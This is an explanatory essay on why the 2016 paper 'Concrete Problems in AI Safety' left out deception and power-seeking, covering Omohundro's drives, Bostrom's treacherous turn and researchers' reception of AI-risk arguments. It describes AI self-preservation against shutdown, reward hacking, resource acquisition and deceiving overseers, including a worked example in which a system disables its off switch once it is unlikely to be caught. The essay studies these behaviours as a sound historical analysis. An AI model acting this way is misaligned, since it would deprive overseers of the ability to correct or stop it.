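# Why "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) left out deception and power-seeking

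## The 2016 paper and the explanations for what it left out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is a 29-page research agenda on how machine-learning systems can cause harm by accident. Such systems learn their behaviour from data or trial and error, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, wrote the paper with John Schulman of OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory half a year old; Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford University; and Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley. Amodei and Olah later helped found the AI company Anthropic. In *Building Anthropic*, an undated conversation among the company's founders, one of them remembers it as the first mainstream paper on AI safety.

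The paper's five problems do not include deception by an AI system or the tendency of goal-directed systems to seek power, both of which have since become central to the field. Neither idea was new. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that very different AI systems would all seek resources, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had discussed both subjects in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which the paper cites. One explanation is that the authors wanted mainstream machine-learning researchers to take them seriously and left out whatever would have put those readers off. This audience explanation is plausible, but there are several competing ones, and it contains more than one claim.

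### The accident and the five problems

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from the poor design of an AI system in real use. This definition excludes harm that somebody intends, such as an attacker using a learning system to break into a website, but not deception or power-seeking. A system that misleads its owner because its designers rewarded the wrong thing has caused an accident in this sense, so the paper's scope cannot by itself explain why it left these topics out.

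The paper traces accidents to three sources. Two of them concern the objective function, the formula that scores how well a system is doing and that training pushes the system to satisfy. The designer may have written down the wrong objective. Or the right objective may cost too much to evaluate often, as when it depends on a person's careful judgement. The remaining source is the learning process, during which a system may do harm because it does not yet understand its surroundings, or because its training did not resemble the place where it ends up working. An imaginary cleaning robot illustrates each of the five problems:

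- Avoiding negative side effects (wrong objective): a robot rewarded only for moving a box knocks over a vase that stands in the way.
- Avoiding reward hacking (wrong objective): a robot rewarded for seeing no mess shuts its eyes.
- Scalable oversight (costly objective): the owner cannot inspect every room for hours, so the robot has to learn from cheaper signs, such as visible dirt.
- Safe exploration (learning process): a robot trying out ways to mop puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet.
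- Robustness to distributional shift (learning process): a robot trained on factory floors uses harsh chemicals in an office.

For each of the five problems, the paper proposes experiments, many of them in toy environments or video games. OpenAI called the problems "very practical" when it announced the paper in *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016).

### The two missing subjects

Deception here means behaviour by an AI system that gives its overseers a false belief, especially about its own aims or conduct. A night watchman deceives his employer if he walks his rounds only when the camera is running, because the employer sees the recording and concludes that someone is guarding the building. A system can deceive in this sense without using words, and the definition leaves open whether it has anything like a human intention to mislead.

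Instrumental power-seeking means acquiring resources, influence or protection from shutdown because these help with almost any goal. Someone who wants to open a bakery and someone who wants to sail around the world might both start by saving money, even if neither cares about money for its own sake. An AI system might similarly acquire computing power or access to accounts. It would also have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't pursue any goal once it was off.

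Neither deception nor power-seeking is one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and neither has its own heading. But Amodei and colleagues mention a robot that hides a mess under the rug, and an owner who saw the clean rug would be deceived by any ordinary standard. How far the omission extends beyond the list of problems is therefore open to interpretation, and the competing explanations disagree about it.

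### Who the audience was

There is no known reviewer whose preferences could explain what "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" left out. People sometimes say the paper omitted what reviewers would have rejected, but this version of the audience explanation does not fit the publication record if taken literally. The paper appeared on 21 June 2016 on arXiv, a public server where researchers post papers without peer review, and a revised version followed on 25 July. The arXiv entry gives no journal or conference, and Google lists the paper only as a preprint. Neither record mentions a submission, though this is weak evidence that there was none, since a rejected or withdrawn paper usually leaves no public record.

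In the conversation among the Anthropic founders, one speaker, apparently Olah, recalls talking to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing the paper. The acknowledgements thank the Brain team for encouraging publication. They also thank individual readers, including Jeff Dean, Peter Norvig and Ilya Sutskever, all prominent in mainstream AI research, and Toby Ord and Jessica Taylor, who worked at institutes devoted to the long-term risks of AI. "Reviewers" therefore has to mean both the colleagues whose support the paper needed before it came out and the wider field that would read it afterwards. A colleague at Google might worry about how a paper from Google would look in the press, while a reader at a university would ask whether it contained anything to work on.

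### Three versions of the audience explanation

The strongest version of this explanation is that the authors believed deception and power-seeking were serious dangers but left them out because of who would read the paper. It depends on both what they believed and why they kept silent. Some of them certainly knew people who discussed such dangers. Karnofsky (2016), in a blog post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described four of the six as friends and technical advisors of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that already counted risks from advanced AI among its causes. Open Philanthropy also lists a 2013 meeting at which Steinhardt and Amodei joined Holden Karnofsky, one of its leaders, to discuss strategy with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI systems far more capable than people. But knowing the arguments doesn't mean they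 accepted them. And if the authors were hiding an interest in these dangers, they hid it badly, since the paper's reference list leads to informal essays on AI safety by Steinhardt and Christiano.

In a milder version of this explanation, the authors concealed nothing. They wanted a list that most colleagues would accept and chose problems accordingly, perhaps favouring those with an existing literature. On this account, they might have held almost any view about deception, and a researcher can openly choose problems this way. Olah's announcement on Google's research blog, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), is consistent with this motive but doesn't prove it. He wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and that concerns needed grounding in real machine-learning research.

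Another possible explanation is that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" kept the ideas and changed only the vocabulary. A reader put off by "the AI deceives its creators" might keep reading if the text said "partially observed goals" instead. If so, it is a mistake to ask why the paper left the ideas out. But this explanation requires the paper to have kept the argument that capable systems in general will have reasons to deceive, and its example of a robot hiding dirt is a case of deception that falls well short of that argument.

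### Four rivals

In the rival explanations, the paper's audience played no part in the decision. The simplest is that nobody could run the experiments. In 2016 the systems at hand recognised speech or played Atari games, and none of them could have formed a plan to mislead its trainer. In a podcast interview published two months after the paper (Conn 2016, *Transcript*), Amodei told his interviewer, the risk researcher Seth Baum, that he was most interested in "problems that we can attack empirically today". The paper complicates this explanation a little, because it includes reward hacking despite describing earlier work on it as mostly theoretical, and suggests how to turn the theory into an experiment. A lack of existing experiments was therefore not enough to keep a subject out, so the explanation holds only if nobody could even design a useful experiment on deception or power-seeking.

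Another possibility is that the authors saw deception and power-seeking as consequences of the five problems, in which case separate headings would have counted the same thing twice. If a robot's reward depends on whether its owner looks pleased, which is easier to check than whether the room is clean, a robot that can hide the mess earns the same reward for less work, so training favours hiding. Similarly, if the reward comes from a sensor, a capable enough agent could secure its reward by taking control of the sensor, and anybody able to reset the sensor would then be in its way. Amodei took roughly this view in the interview that Conn published, saying that giving the five problems to a system more powerful than humans leads to some of Bostrom's scenarios. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, likewise judged the problems relevant to both near-term and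 long-term safety, though she had commented on a draft, so her reading is not wholly independent. This reasoning accounts more readily for deception as a trick for getting reward now than for a system that behaves well throughout training in order to pursue some other aim later.

Another possibility is that the authors doubted Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument that agents with very different goals will share aims such as gathering resources and staying switched on. Someone could accept this argument for an ideal maximiser and still doubt that a trained neural network would resemble one. In the transcript from Conn, Amodei told Baum that extreme scenarios might come eventually and that he was glad somebody was thinking about them. This suggests that he did not reject the argument outright, though he could still have had milder doubts. His remarks are not evidence of what the other five authors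 thought.

The last rival explanation is that the theory was not yet developed enough. People discussing AI risk before 2016 mostly took the system's goal as given and asked what would follow from it. Explaining why a trained system might deceive its trainers over a long period also requires an account of how training could produce a system with an aim different from the one it was rewarded for, and why such a system would behave well in the meantime. The name for this case, deceptive alignment, dates from 2019. If nobody had worked the idea out in 2016, its absence can be explained without a motive. This explains the omission of long-term deception well but that of power-seeking poorly, since Omohundro had published his argument about power-seeking eight years earlier.

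### What each explanation predicts

The explanations are hard to distinguish using the paper alone, so the table also includes evidence from what the authors wrote elsewhere around the same time, what other people published for the same readers, and what the authors did afterwards.

| Explanation | The paper's text | The authors' other writing | Other people's papers | The authors' later conduct |
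|---|---|---|---|---|
| They held the worries and kept silent | Hints at most | Plain statements of the worries to friendlier readers | Open discussion meets a cold reception | They speak up once the field's mood changes |
| They chose problems colleagues would accept | Familiar problems with an existing literature | Wider range of problems than in the paper | The two subjects stay mostly outside mainstream venues | They describe the list as a compromise |
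| They changed the vocabulary | The same arguments under neutral names | The same arguments under blunter names | Similar renaming | They point to passages that covered the subjects |
| Nobody could run the experiments | Experiments for every problem | The same demand for experiments, even among friends | Theory only | They start experiments when models become capable enough |
| The two subjects follow from the five problems | Cases of both inside the five | The derivation spelled out | Others treat them as special cases too | They go on deriving them and add no new headings |
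| They doubted the drive arguments | No role for the drives | Objections to the arguments | Only believers discuss the drives | Little work on them, or an announced change of mind |
| Nobody had worked out the idea of a trained system with its own aims | Every goal comes from the designer | No clear account there either | No clear account anywhere | Work begins after the theory arrives |

Several of these explanations can be true together. Six people wrote the paper, and their reasons may have differed. Deception and power-seeking may also have been left out for different reasons. But some of the explanations exclude each other. An author who doubted the drive arguments could not have been keeping quiet about believing them, and no one could have renamed an argument that had not yet been worked out.

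The two explanations that are hardest to separate are that the authors wanted problems they could study by experiment and that they wanted their work to be accepted. Amodei told Baum, in the interview that Conn published, that much of the scepticism about long-term risk, including the AI researcher Oren Etzioni's, came from vagueness, because people could not see how to work on it. If he was right, a list of testable problems was also the list most likely to please sceptics, so evidence that the authors cared about experiments supports both explanations equally. Telling them apart would require checking whether the authors asked for the same concreteness when no sceptic was reading.

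"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" may have left out deception and power-seeking because the field was reluctant to discuss extreme risks, or because models were not yet capable enough to study for deception. What an author did later is of limited help in deciding between these explanations, because both conditions changed over the same years after 2016. Someone who took up the subject then might have been waiting for either change. Writing from before June 2016 for readers who already took long-term risk seriously avoids this problem, because neither change had happened yet.

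## 2008 to 2015: the drive arguments and who knew them

A research agenda that covered power-seeking or deception in 2016 could have drawn mainly on Omohundro and Bostrom. Bostrom generalised Omohundro's case for power-seeking in 2012 and added an account of deception in 2014. A machine-learning researcher could reasonably have accepted some steps of these arguments and rejected others.

### Omohundro's drives

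*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2008) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal could still be harmful. Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that a system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it. The system need not feel an urge. He presented the argument at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, a small field that aimed to build machines with the full range of human abilities and was well outside mainstream machine learning.

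In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his ten-minute presentation, Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. He claimed the argument applied equally to neural networks, theorem provers and every other design. His example was a chess-playing robot.

Omohundro's derivation begins with self-improvement. A chess robot that finds a better algorithm will play better in every later game, so changing its own software is one of the most valuable things it can do, but also one of the riskiest, since a change that accidentally altered its goal would spoil every later game. Omohundro concluded that such a system would study itself closely and make its goals explicit before changing anything. He didn't expect barriers to help much. A robot denied access to its own code, for example, could build a second program to do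 the forbidden computation.

The next step uses the economic idea of a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given that action. An agent is rational in this sense if it always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Omohundro relied on a theorem, which he traced to John von Neumann, that any agent that doesn't behave this way can lose resources and get nothing in return. For instance, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel and never be better off. Competition in markets and in evolution removes only the weaknesses that a rival is already exploiting. Omohundro argued that a self-improving system would look for all its possible weaknesses and remove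 them in advance, so it would come to resemble the rational agent of economic theory.

The remaining drives follow from maximising expected utility. The chess robot would protect its utility function, because a future version of itself that also valued checkers would play less chess. It would prevent people from turning it off, because it could not play at all once it was off. It would also acquire space, time, free energy and matter, which help with almost any goal, and it would have no built-in concern for the people it harmed.

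Omohundro allowed some exceptions to the drive to preserve a utility function. A system whose goal was to store a utility function equal to zero would rewrite the one it had. If memory was scarce, a system might delete parts of its utility function that it never expected to use. It might also adopt a desire for revenge to deter attackers, an example he credited to the researcher Carl Shulman. He thought a further danger, which he called wireheading, depended on how the system's goal was designed. A chess robot whose goal is to increase its internal count of wins can do so without playing, but changing the counter doesn't help a robot whose goal is to win real games. Amodei and colleagues did return to this topic in the 2016 paper, where they described reward hacking as a generalisation of wireheading.

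Deception is not one of Omohundro's drives. A passage in his later restatement, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), describes it as a threat from others that a system would have reason to detect. But a robot that benefits from staying on also benefits if its owner sees no reason to turn it off, so self-protection could easily lead it to deceive its owner.

### Bostrom's convergent goals and the treacherous turn

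In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom divided the case for danger into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a highly intelligent system could care only about calculating the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

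This is more cautious than Omohundro's claim about almost every sufficiently powerful system. Bostrom credited Omohundro with two pioneering papers on the subject but disliked the word "drive", because it suggests a psychological urge. People file tax returns in order to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He discussed five convergent goals and gave reasons why each might not apply:

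| Intermediate goal | Why it helps | When the reason weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | A copy could do the work equally well |
| Keeping the same final goals | A future self with other goals would pursue those instead | Others will only make deals with an agent that changes its goals |
| Better reasoning and knowledge | Better decisions make success more likely | The agent has reliable advisers, or learning costs too much |
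| Better technology | The same materials produce more | Development costs more than it returns |
| More resources | Matter, energy and computing power serve almost any goal | Rivals already hold the resources, or the agent cannot use them cheaply |

Giving the system a modest goal does not necessarily avoid the problem. Bostrom imagined an agent whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it might still be slightly unsure that it had counted correctly or that every paperclip met the specification. Each check would make success slightly more probable. If using resources had no downside for the agent and no other action had a higher expected utility, it would keep acquiring them to run more checks. The argument assumes that the agent maximises the probability of success, whereas most people would stop once they were sure enough.

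At the end of the 2012 paper, Bostrom pointed out that a system might cooperate with people only as long as cooperation served its goal. In *Superintelligence* he developed this into a scenario he called the treacherous turn. While the system is weak, it cooperates, increasingly well as it becomes more intelligent. Once it is strong enough, it attacks without warning and begins to reshape the world according to its final goals.

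In the deceptive version of this story, the system behaves well because its developers would otherwise change it or shut it down. They can learn little about its goals by watching it in a test environment, since a system with good goals would behave well there too. Bostrom also described a treacherous turn that requires no plan to mislead anyone. In his example, a system's goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first the best method it can find is to do useful work, but its behaviour changes when it becomes capable of implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

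### A worked example

Suppose a system will certainly complete its task unless someone switches it off first, in which case it will fail. There is a 20 per cent chance that someone will switch it off. Success has utility V, where V is any positive number, and failure has utility 0.

If the system leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.8 × V + 0.2 × 0, or 0.8V. If it can disable the switch without losing any utility, its expected utility is V, a gain of 0.2V. The gain is 2 if the task is watering a garden and V is 10, and 200 if the task is designing a vaccine and V is 1,000. The gain is positive whatever the task is, so the argument does not require a system with hostile goals.

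A small change to the example produces a treacherous turn. Suppose the developers would immediately shut the system down if they caught it trying to disable the switch. A weak system that they would catch half the time has a 50 per cent chance of completing its task if it tries and an 80 per cent chance if it doesn't, so it leaves the switch alone. A stronger system with the same goal, which they would catch only 5 per cent of the time, has a 95 per cent chance if it tries, so it does. The example can also include deception. If looking trustworthy reduces the chance of a switch-off from 20 to 10 per cent, it is worth 0.1V to the system, whether or not the developers' trust is justified.

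The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- The system compares actions by their expected effect on the task and chooses the best.
- It knows that the switch exists and what would happen if someone used it.
- It has a way to disable the switch, and doing so costs less than 0.2V.
- The task would still be unfinished at the time of the switch-off.
- The utility function gives no credit for allowing a shutdown and no penalty for preventing one.

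A designer could change the last of these by giving shutdown the same utility as success, V. In the original example, the system would then have no reason to touch the switch. But if the task has only a 90 per cent chance of success when the system keeps running, shutdown is worth V and running is worth 0.9V, so the system would gain by getting somebody to switch it off. In *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk given at Google after the 2016 paper, the director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described a more careful repair, which makes the two options exactly equal in expected utility. This system would not tamper with the button, but it would also have no reason to keep the button working, and might approve a software update that removed it. Formal models of this problem had begun to appear by 2015.

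### Objections

Some of the objections Omohundro met were easy to answer. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), published five months before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", he recalled people telling him that the argument treated machines as if they were human, or that it applied only to evolved or emotional systems. The switch example involves neither evolution nor emotion. He conceded that the drives would not apply to "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, but thought few real systems would have them.

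More substantial criticism came from researchers who took the risk seriously. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) included Omohundro's paper among five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They judged it much better as a warning about what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. In *AI prediction case study 5*, an online version of this analysis, they considered it almost certainly true that a general AI system could develop the drives. To claim that it very probably would, they argued, Omohundro needed assumptions he had not established.

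One of these assumptions concerns the theorem about rational agents. In theory, an agent that does not maximise expected utility can lose resources, but it doesn't follow that it will lose many in practice or that it will try to become a maximiser. People buy overpriced extended warranties, for example, but they don't keep making bad trades until they are bankrupt. Calculating expected utility exactly also takes too much computation for any real system. And an agent that is not yet a maximiser might consider the change dangerous, because a maximiser sacrifices everything its utility function leaves out. If the agent did not fully understand its own values, it could write them down incorrectly and permanently lose something it cared about. These objections considerably weaken Omohundro's derivation of the drives, but they do not apply to a system that designers have built to maximise a score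 from the start.

Armstrong and his co-authors also offered humans as counterexamples, since many people turn down powerful careers or make no effort to become more rational. A reader replied in the comments that the argument allows for this, because intelligence and money are means, and spending money on a trip to Tahiti doesn't show that money is useless. The reply works for people who give up a means for something they value more. But if any choice can count as pursuing some goal, the argument no longer predicts much. The case study made the same point about utility functions, since every sequence of decisions maximises some utility function if the function can be complicated enough. Predicting that a system will seek power therefore also requires assuming that its goals are fairly simple, and predicting that this will be dangerous requires assuming that it will seek power at people's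 expense. The case study called these assumptions plausible but unproven.

Machine-learning researchers also had reason to doubt that a trained neural network would resemble the agents in these arguments, because an image classifier of the time had no representation of its off switch and could not rewrite its code.

### What the authors knew

These arguments were easy to come across by 2015. *Superintelligence reading group*, a public online programme on Bostrom's book, devoted one week to convergent goals and another to the treacherous turn. *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*, a press release on Cision, promoted a journal article by Omohundro with the example of a robot that cannot win games once unplugged. The argument also had support in mainstream AI from Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook, who wrote in 2014 that any sufficiently capable system would prefer to preserve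 itself and acquire resources in order to succeed at its task. MIRI later quoted this passage in the talk at Google.

Amodei and colleagues knew of Bostrom's book, which they cite twice in their introduction. The first citation concerns the longer-term implications of powerful AI. The second gives the book as an example of public discussion of extreme scenarios, and they describe the risk as one of "misspecified objective functions in superintelligent agents". That describes how a system might get a harmful goal, but leaves out Bostrom's arguments about what almost any goal would lead it to do.

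A citation does not prove that anyone read the book carefully, but in the August 2016 interview that Conn published, Amodei said he had been aware of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky "for a while", had read their work and found it "quite thought provoking". Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had been warning about smarter-than-human AI for years. Amodei gave the interview after the paper came out, but he presented this reading as part of the thinking that went into the paper.

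"Concrete Problems" does not cite Omohundro. This is only weak evidence that the authors didn't know his argument, since they could have learned it from Bostrom. *Superintelligence* has a chapter with the same title as Bostrom's 2012 paper, which argues that a superintelligent AI would be likely to preserve itself and acquire resources.

The acknowledgements show how close the authors were to people who worked on these questions. "Concrete Problems" thanks Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Bostrom had thanked Ord for his comments on "The Superintelligent Will", and in that paper he cited Daniel Dewey's 2011 work on giving AI systems values. "Concrete Problems" also thanks Dewey, a former researcher at the institute who by 2016 was working on risks from advanced AI at the Open Philanthropy Project, and Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who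 had also moved from the institute to Open Philanthropy. The other two are Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI. The acknowledgements don't record what any of the five said about the draft, so they can't show whether the authors rejected a suggestion to include a section on power-seeking or deception.

This evidence is stronger for some of the six authors than for others. Amodei described his own reading, but this evidence links Olah, Schulman and Mané to the arguments only through the paper they signed and the people they thanked in it. Still, any one author could have raised the subject with the other five, so ignorance cannot explain the omission. This does not show that the six believed the arguments. Armstrong and his co-authors had published a critique of Omohundro's paper, and they accepted only the weaker of its two claims.

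## 2014 to 2016: how machine-learning researchers received talk of speculative AI risk

The audience explanation works only if machine-learning researchers would have thought less of a paper for discussing deception or power-seeking. In the two years before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", several leading researchers publicly dismissed the danger of superintelligent machines, sometimes with ridicule. Over the same period, thousands of people signed a letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Someone could want AI systems to be safe and still consider talk of superintelligence a waste of time.

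### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known dismissal came from Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, who had previously taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google. In an early 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared preventing AI from turning evil to combating overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be badly overcrowded in hundreds of years, but nobody can do anything useful about that today. He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he didn't know how to work on that productively.

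Ng made the comparison again at a conference in March 2016, three months before "Concrete Problems" appeared (Higginbotham 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). In *Andrew Ng Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, he added that fears of killer AI were already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom" when they should be preparing for job losses. Amodei had worked at Baidu before moving to Google, so he very probably knew Ng's opinion.

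Ng's comparison of worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars combines the objection that superintelligence is far away with the objection that no useful work on it is possible yet. Conn, introducing her interview with Amodei and Baum, replied that if people could prevent overpopulation in advance, they would have good reason to do it. This answers the first objection but not the second. Ng was also talking about machines that become evil or conscious, which neither Omohundro's argument nor Bostrom's requires. But a reader who knew the subject mainly through remarks like Ng's could easily have assumed that a section on power-seeking was about malicious robots.

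### Etzioni and his survey

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, disputed a premise of the drive arguments. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quoted him as writing that the popular dystopian vision of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". If a highly intelligent system only answered questions, it might have no use for money or protection from shutdown.

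Etzioni objected to the attention that Bostrom's book was getting, not to safety research. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites a 1994 paper in which he and Daniel Weld called on the field to formalise the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, that robots must not harm humans.

In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers it honours for long and significant contributions. The only question was when "we" would achieve superintelligence, using Bostrom's definition of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Eighty fellows (41 per cent) answered. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent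 never (AI Impacts, *Etzioni 2016 survey*).

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a subtitle claiming that few of the people who should know believed AI was a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that he hadn't asked about threats. Etzioni had treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and therefore as no threat. Russell, one of the best-known people warning about the risk, had chosen "more than 25 years" himself. He and Dafoe pointed out that the same answers could have supported a headline that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. They also defended an earlier survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, which Bostrom had cited and which did include a question about outcomes. More than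 half of the respondents gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad on balance or catastrophic.

The reply is convincing, since an expected date is not an opinion about danger. The tone of Etzioni's article is better evidence of stigma than his percentages. He quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. In a response to Dafoe and Russell's November article, Etzioni said he should not have used the quotation and had apologised to Bostrom. Etzioni's article came out three months after "Concrete Problems", too late to have influenced it, but this kind of contempt is unlikely to have first arisen in those months.

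### The White House meetings and the Stanford report

The White House held four public meetings on AI in the summer of 2016. Conn, who worked for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with long-term risks, watched all of them. She recalled that researchers were often "very adamant" that the talks should cover only short-term issues, and that they "definitely didn't want to think about superintelligence". Baum, who attended one of the meetings, had the same impression. But Conn noticed that when these researchers described their own work, they often raised problems of control and transparency that would also matter for more advanced systems.

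The organisers were responsible for some of this emphasis. The July meeting had "in the Near-Term" in its title, and according to NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium*, it concentrated on decisions in the next five to ten years. Speakers who kept to short-term issues there were following the programme. Another meeting, a week after "Concrete Problems" appeared, was devoted to safety and control.

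Only the first two meetings took place before the paper was released. Conn (2016) reported in *The White House Considers the Future of AI* that Etzioni opened the first meeting by saying there was plenty of time to deal with long-term concerns and that the field should work on issues such as jobs and privacy. When an audience member questioned him, he said that people should expect more unexpected behaviour as software became more complex. Other speakers asked what to do about an AI system that didn't behave as intended or that learned bad behaviour from a new owner. The first problem is close to what Amodei and colleagues called an accident. The government was more open to long-term questions than many of the speakers were. Its final report, released in October, recommended research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them, which MIRI noted with approval in *White House submissions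 and report on AI safety* (2016).

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) came closer to an official verdict. A panel of 17, including Etzioni, wrote it for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). The panel found no cause for concern that AI was "an imminent threat to humankind". It added that nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to in the near future, a passage quoted in The Morning Paper's *Artificial Intelligence and life in 2030* (2016).

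The panel's claim bears directly on deception and power-seeking, because a system with no long-term goals would have no reason to hide its aims until it was stronger or to accumulate resources for later. But the claim was limited to the near future, and Bostrom had said that his argument didn't depend on an imminent breakthrough. The panel's report came out in September, so, like Etzioni's article, it shows what senior researchers thought in 2016 but cannot have influenced "Concrete Problems in AI Safety."

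### The critics cited in the paper

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentioned this controversy in its introduction. It said that accidents could be discussed without extreme scenarios, and that invoking them could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision, as noted by some critics". It cited two critics, Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence, who had both reviewed *Superintelligence*.

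Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, called the opening chapters of Bostrom's book the best survey he had seen of the possible routes to superhuman intelligence (*Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, 2014, published in a journal the following year). But he thought the rest of the book treated intelligence as a single quantity that could grow almost without limit, and that Bostrom's expectation of a rapid rise from human to superhuman intelligence depended on this assumption. He pointed out that a machine running a tenth as fast as another can still do everything the faster one can, given ten times as long. He also doubted that more intelligence always brings more power. Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a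 mouse.

Davis also thought that teaching a machine human ethics was one of the easier problems in AI. A machine good at manipulating people would need to understand what they consider moral, and he saw no technical reason why it would then be hard to make the machine act morally. He suggested choosing a group of admirable people and telling the machine to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The people would have to be dead, so that the machine couldn't manipulate their preferences. If a robot might try to preserve itself, he suggested that its builders hide a device inside it that would cut the power, or set off a small grenade, when it received a signal.

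These proposals don't solve the problem of deception. A system could understand people's idea of honesty and still deceive them, as a con artist does, and if it appeared trustworthy, its owner would see no reason to use a hidden off switch. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) complained that Davis was attacking stronger claims than Bostrom had made, such as the claim that a generally intelligent machine would be easy to build. Davis did consider general AI potentially dangerous. He had no objection to rules that would halt research far short of human intelligence, although he didn't expect them to affect anyone's work in the foreseeable future.

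Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, complained that Bostrom never defined intelligence and made little use of uncertainty. Predictions become less accurate the further ahead they reach, until extra computing power hardly helps, so Lawrence expected an intelligent system to hold back when it couldn't foresee the results of its actions. He thought Bostrom's paperclip maker was behaving unintelligently, although in Bostrom's example it lost nothing by making the extra checks.

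The deeper disagreement is about whether a superintelligent system could have such a simple goal. Lawrence observed that the objective functions in real machine-learning systems suited narrow tasks, such as classifying images, and didn't resemble the final goals in Bostrom's book. He argued that even the simplest human balances several conflicting goals, so a machine with only one would be worse than people in an important respect and would not count as superintelligent. This is partly a dispute about the word "superintelligent", since a machine could be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense without having sensible values. But Lawrence's observation about objective functions was also a reason to doubt that the drive arguments applied to the systems his colleagues were building.

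He also objected that many readers took a philosopher's book to be about machine learning, and he worried that its less plausible ideas would shape the debate about his field. He would have preferred readers to worry about existing systems that could predict people's behaviour from personal data. The disagreement was civil, and Bostrom's institute invited him to give a seminar on it.

Both reviews support the charge of imprecision. Davis noted that Bostrom gave neither a date nor a probability, and Lawrence wanted a definition of the central term. Both reviewers also argued that Bostrom was wrong on important points, but Amodei and colleagues cited them only for the charge of imprecision, which they could do whether they privately agreed with Bostrom or with his critics. Neither reviewer objected mainly to Bostrom's lack of experiments, so the demand for problems "ready for experimentation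 today" came from Amodei and colleagues themselves.

### Support for safety research

The Future of Life Institute published the letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* in January 2015. Amodei and colleagues reported that it had 8,600 signatures, many from members of the research community. The signatories called for research on how to get the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls, and a separate document listed research priorities. Signing took little courage, because people could support such research without having any opinion about superintelligence. But the letter shows that concern about safety was respectable well before June 2016. A year after the letter, Yann LeCun, head of AI research at Facebook, organised a symposium at New York University where leading researchers discussed how to make sure the field had a good future (Tegmark, 2016,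 *The Future of AI*).

Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI, and Eric Horvitz, a former president, went further than the letter in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a guest post written during the association's meeting that January, and *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015), an article in a magazine for computer scientists. They were sceptical about an intelligence explosion, in which a system repeatedly designs more intelligent versions of itself, because computational complexity limits what any algorithm can learn or work out. But they wrote that computer scientists must continue to investigate the loss of control of machine intelligence "via any pathway", even if they judged the risk to be very small and remote. They also asked for deeper study of superintelligence.

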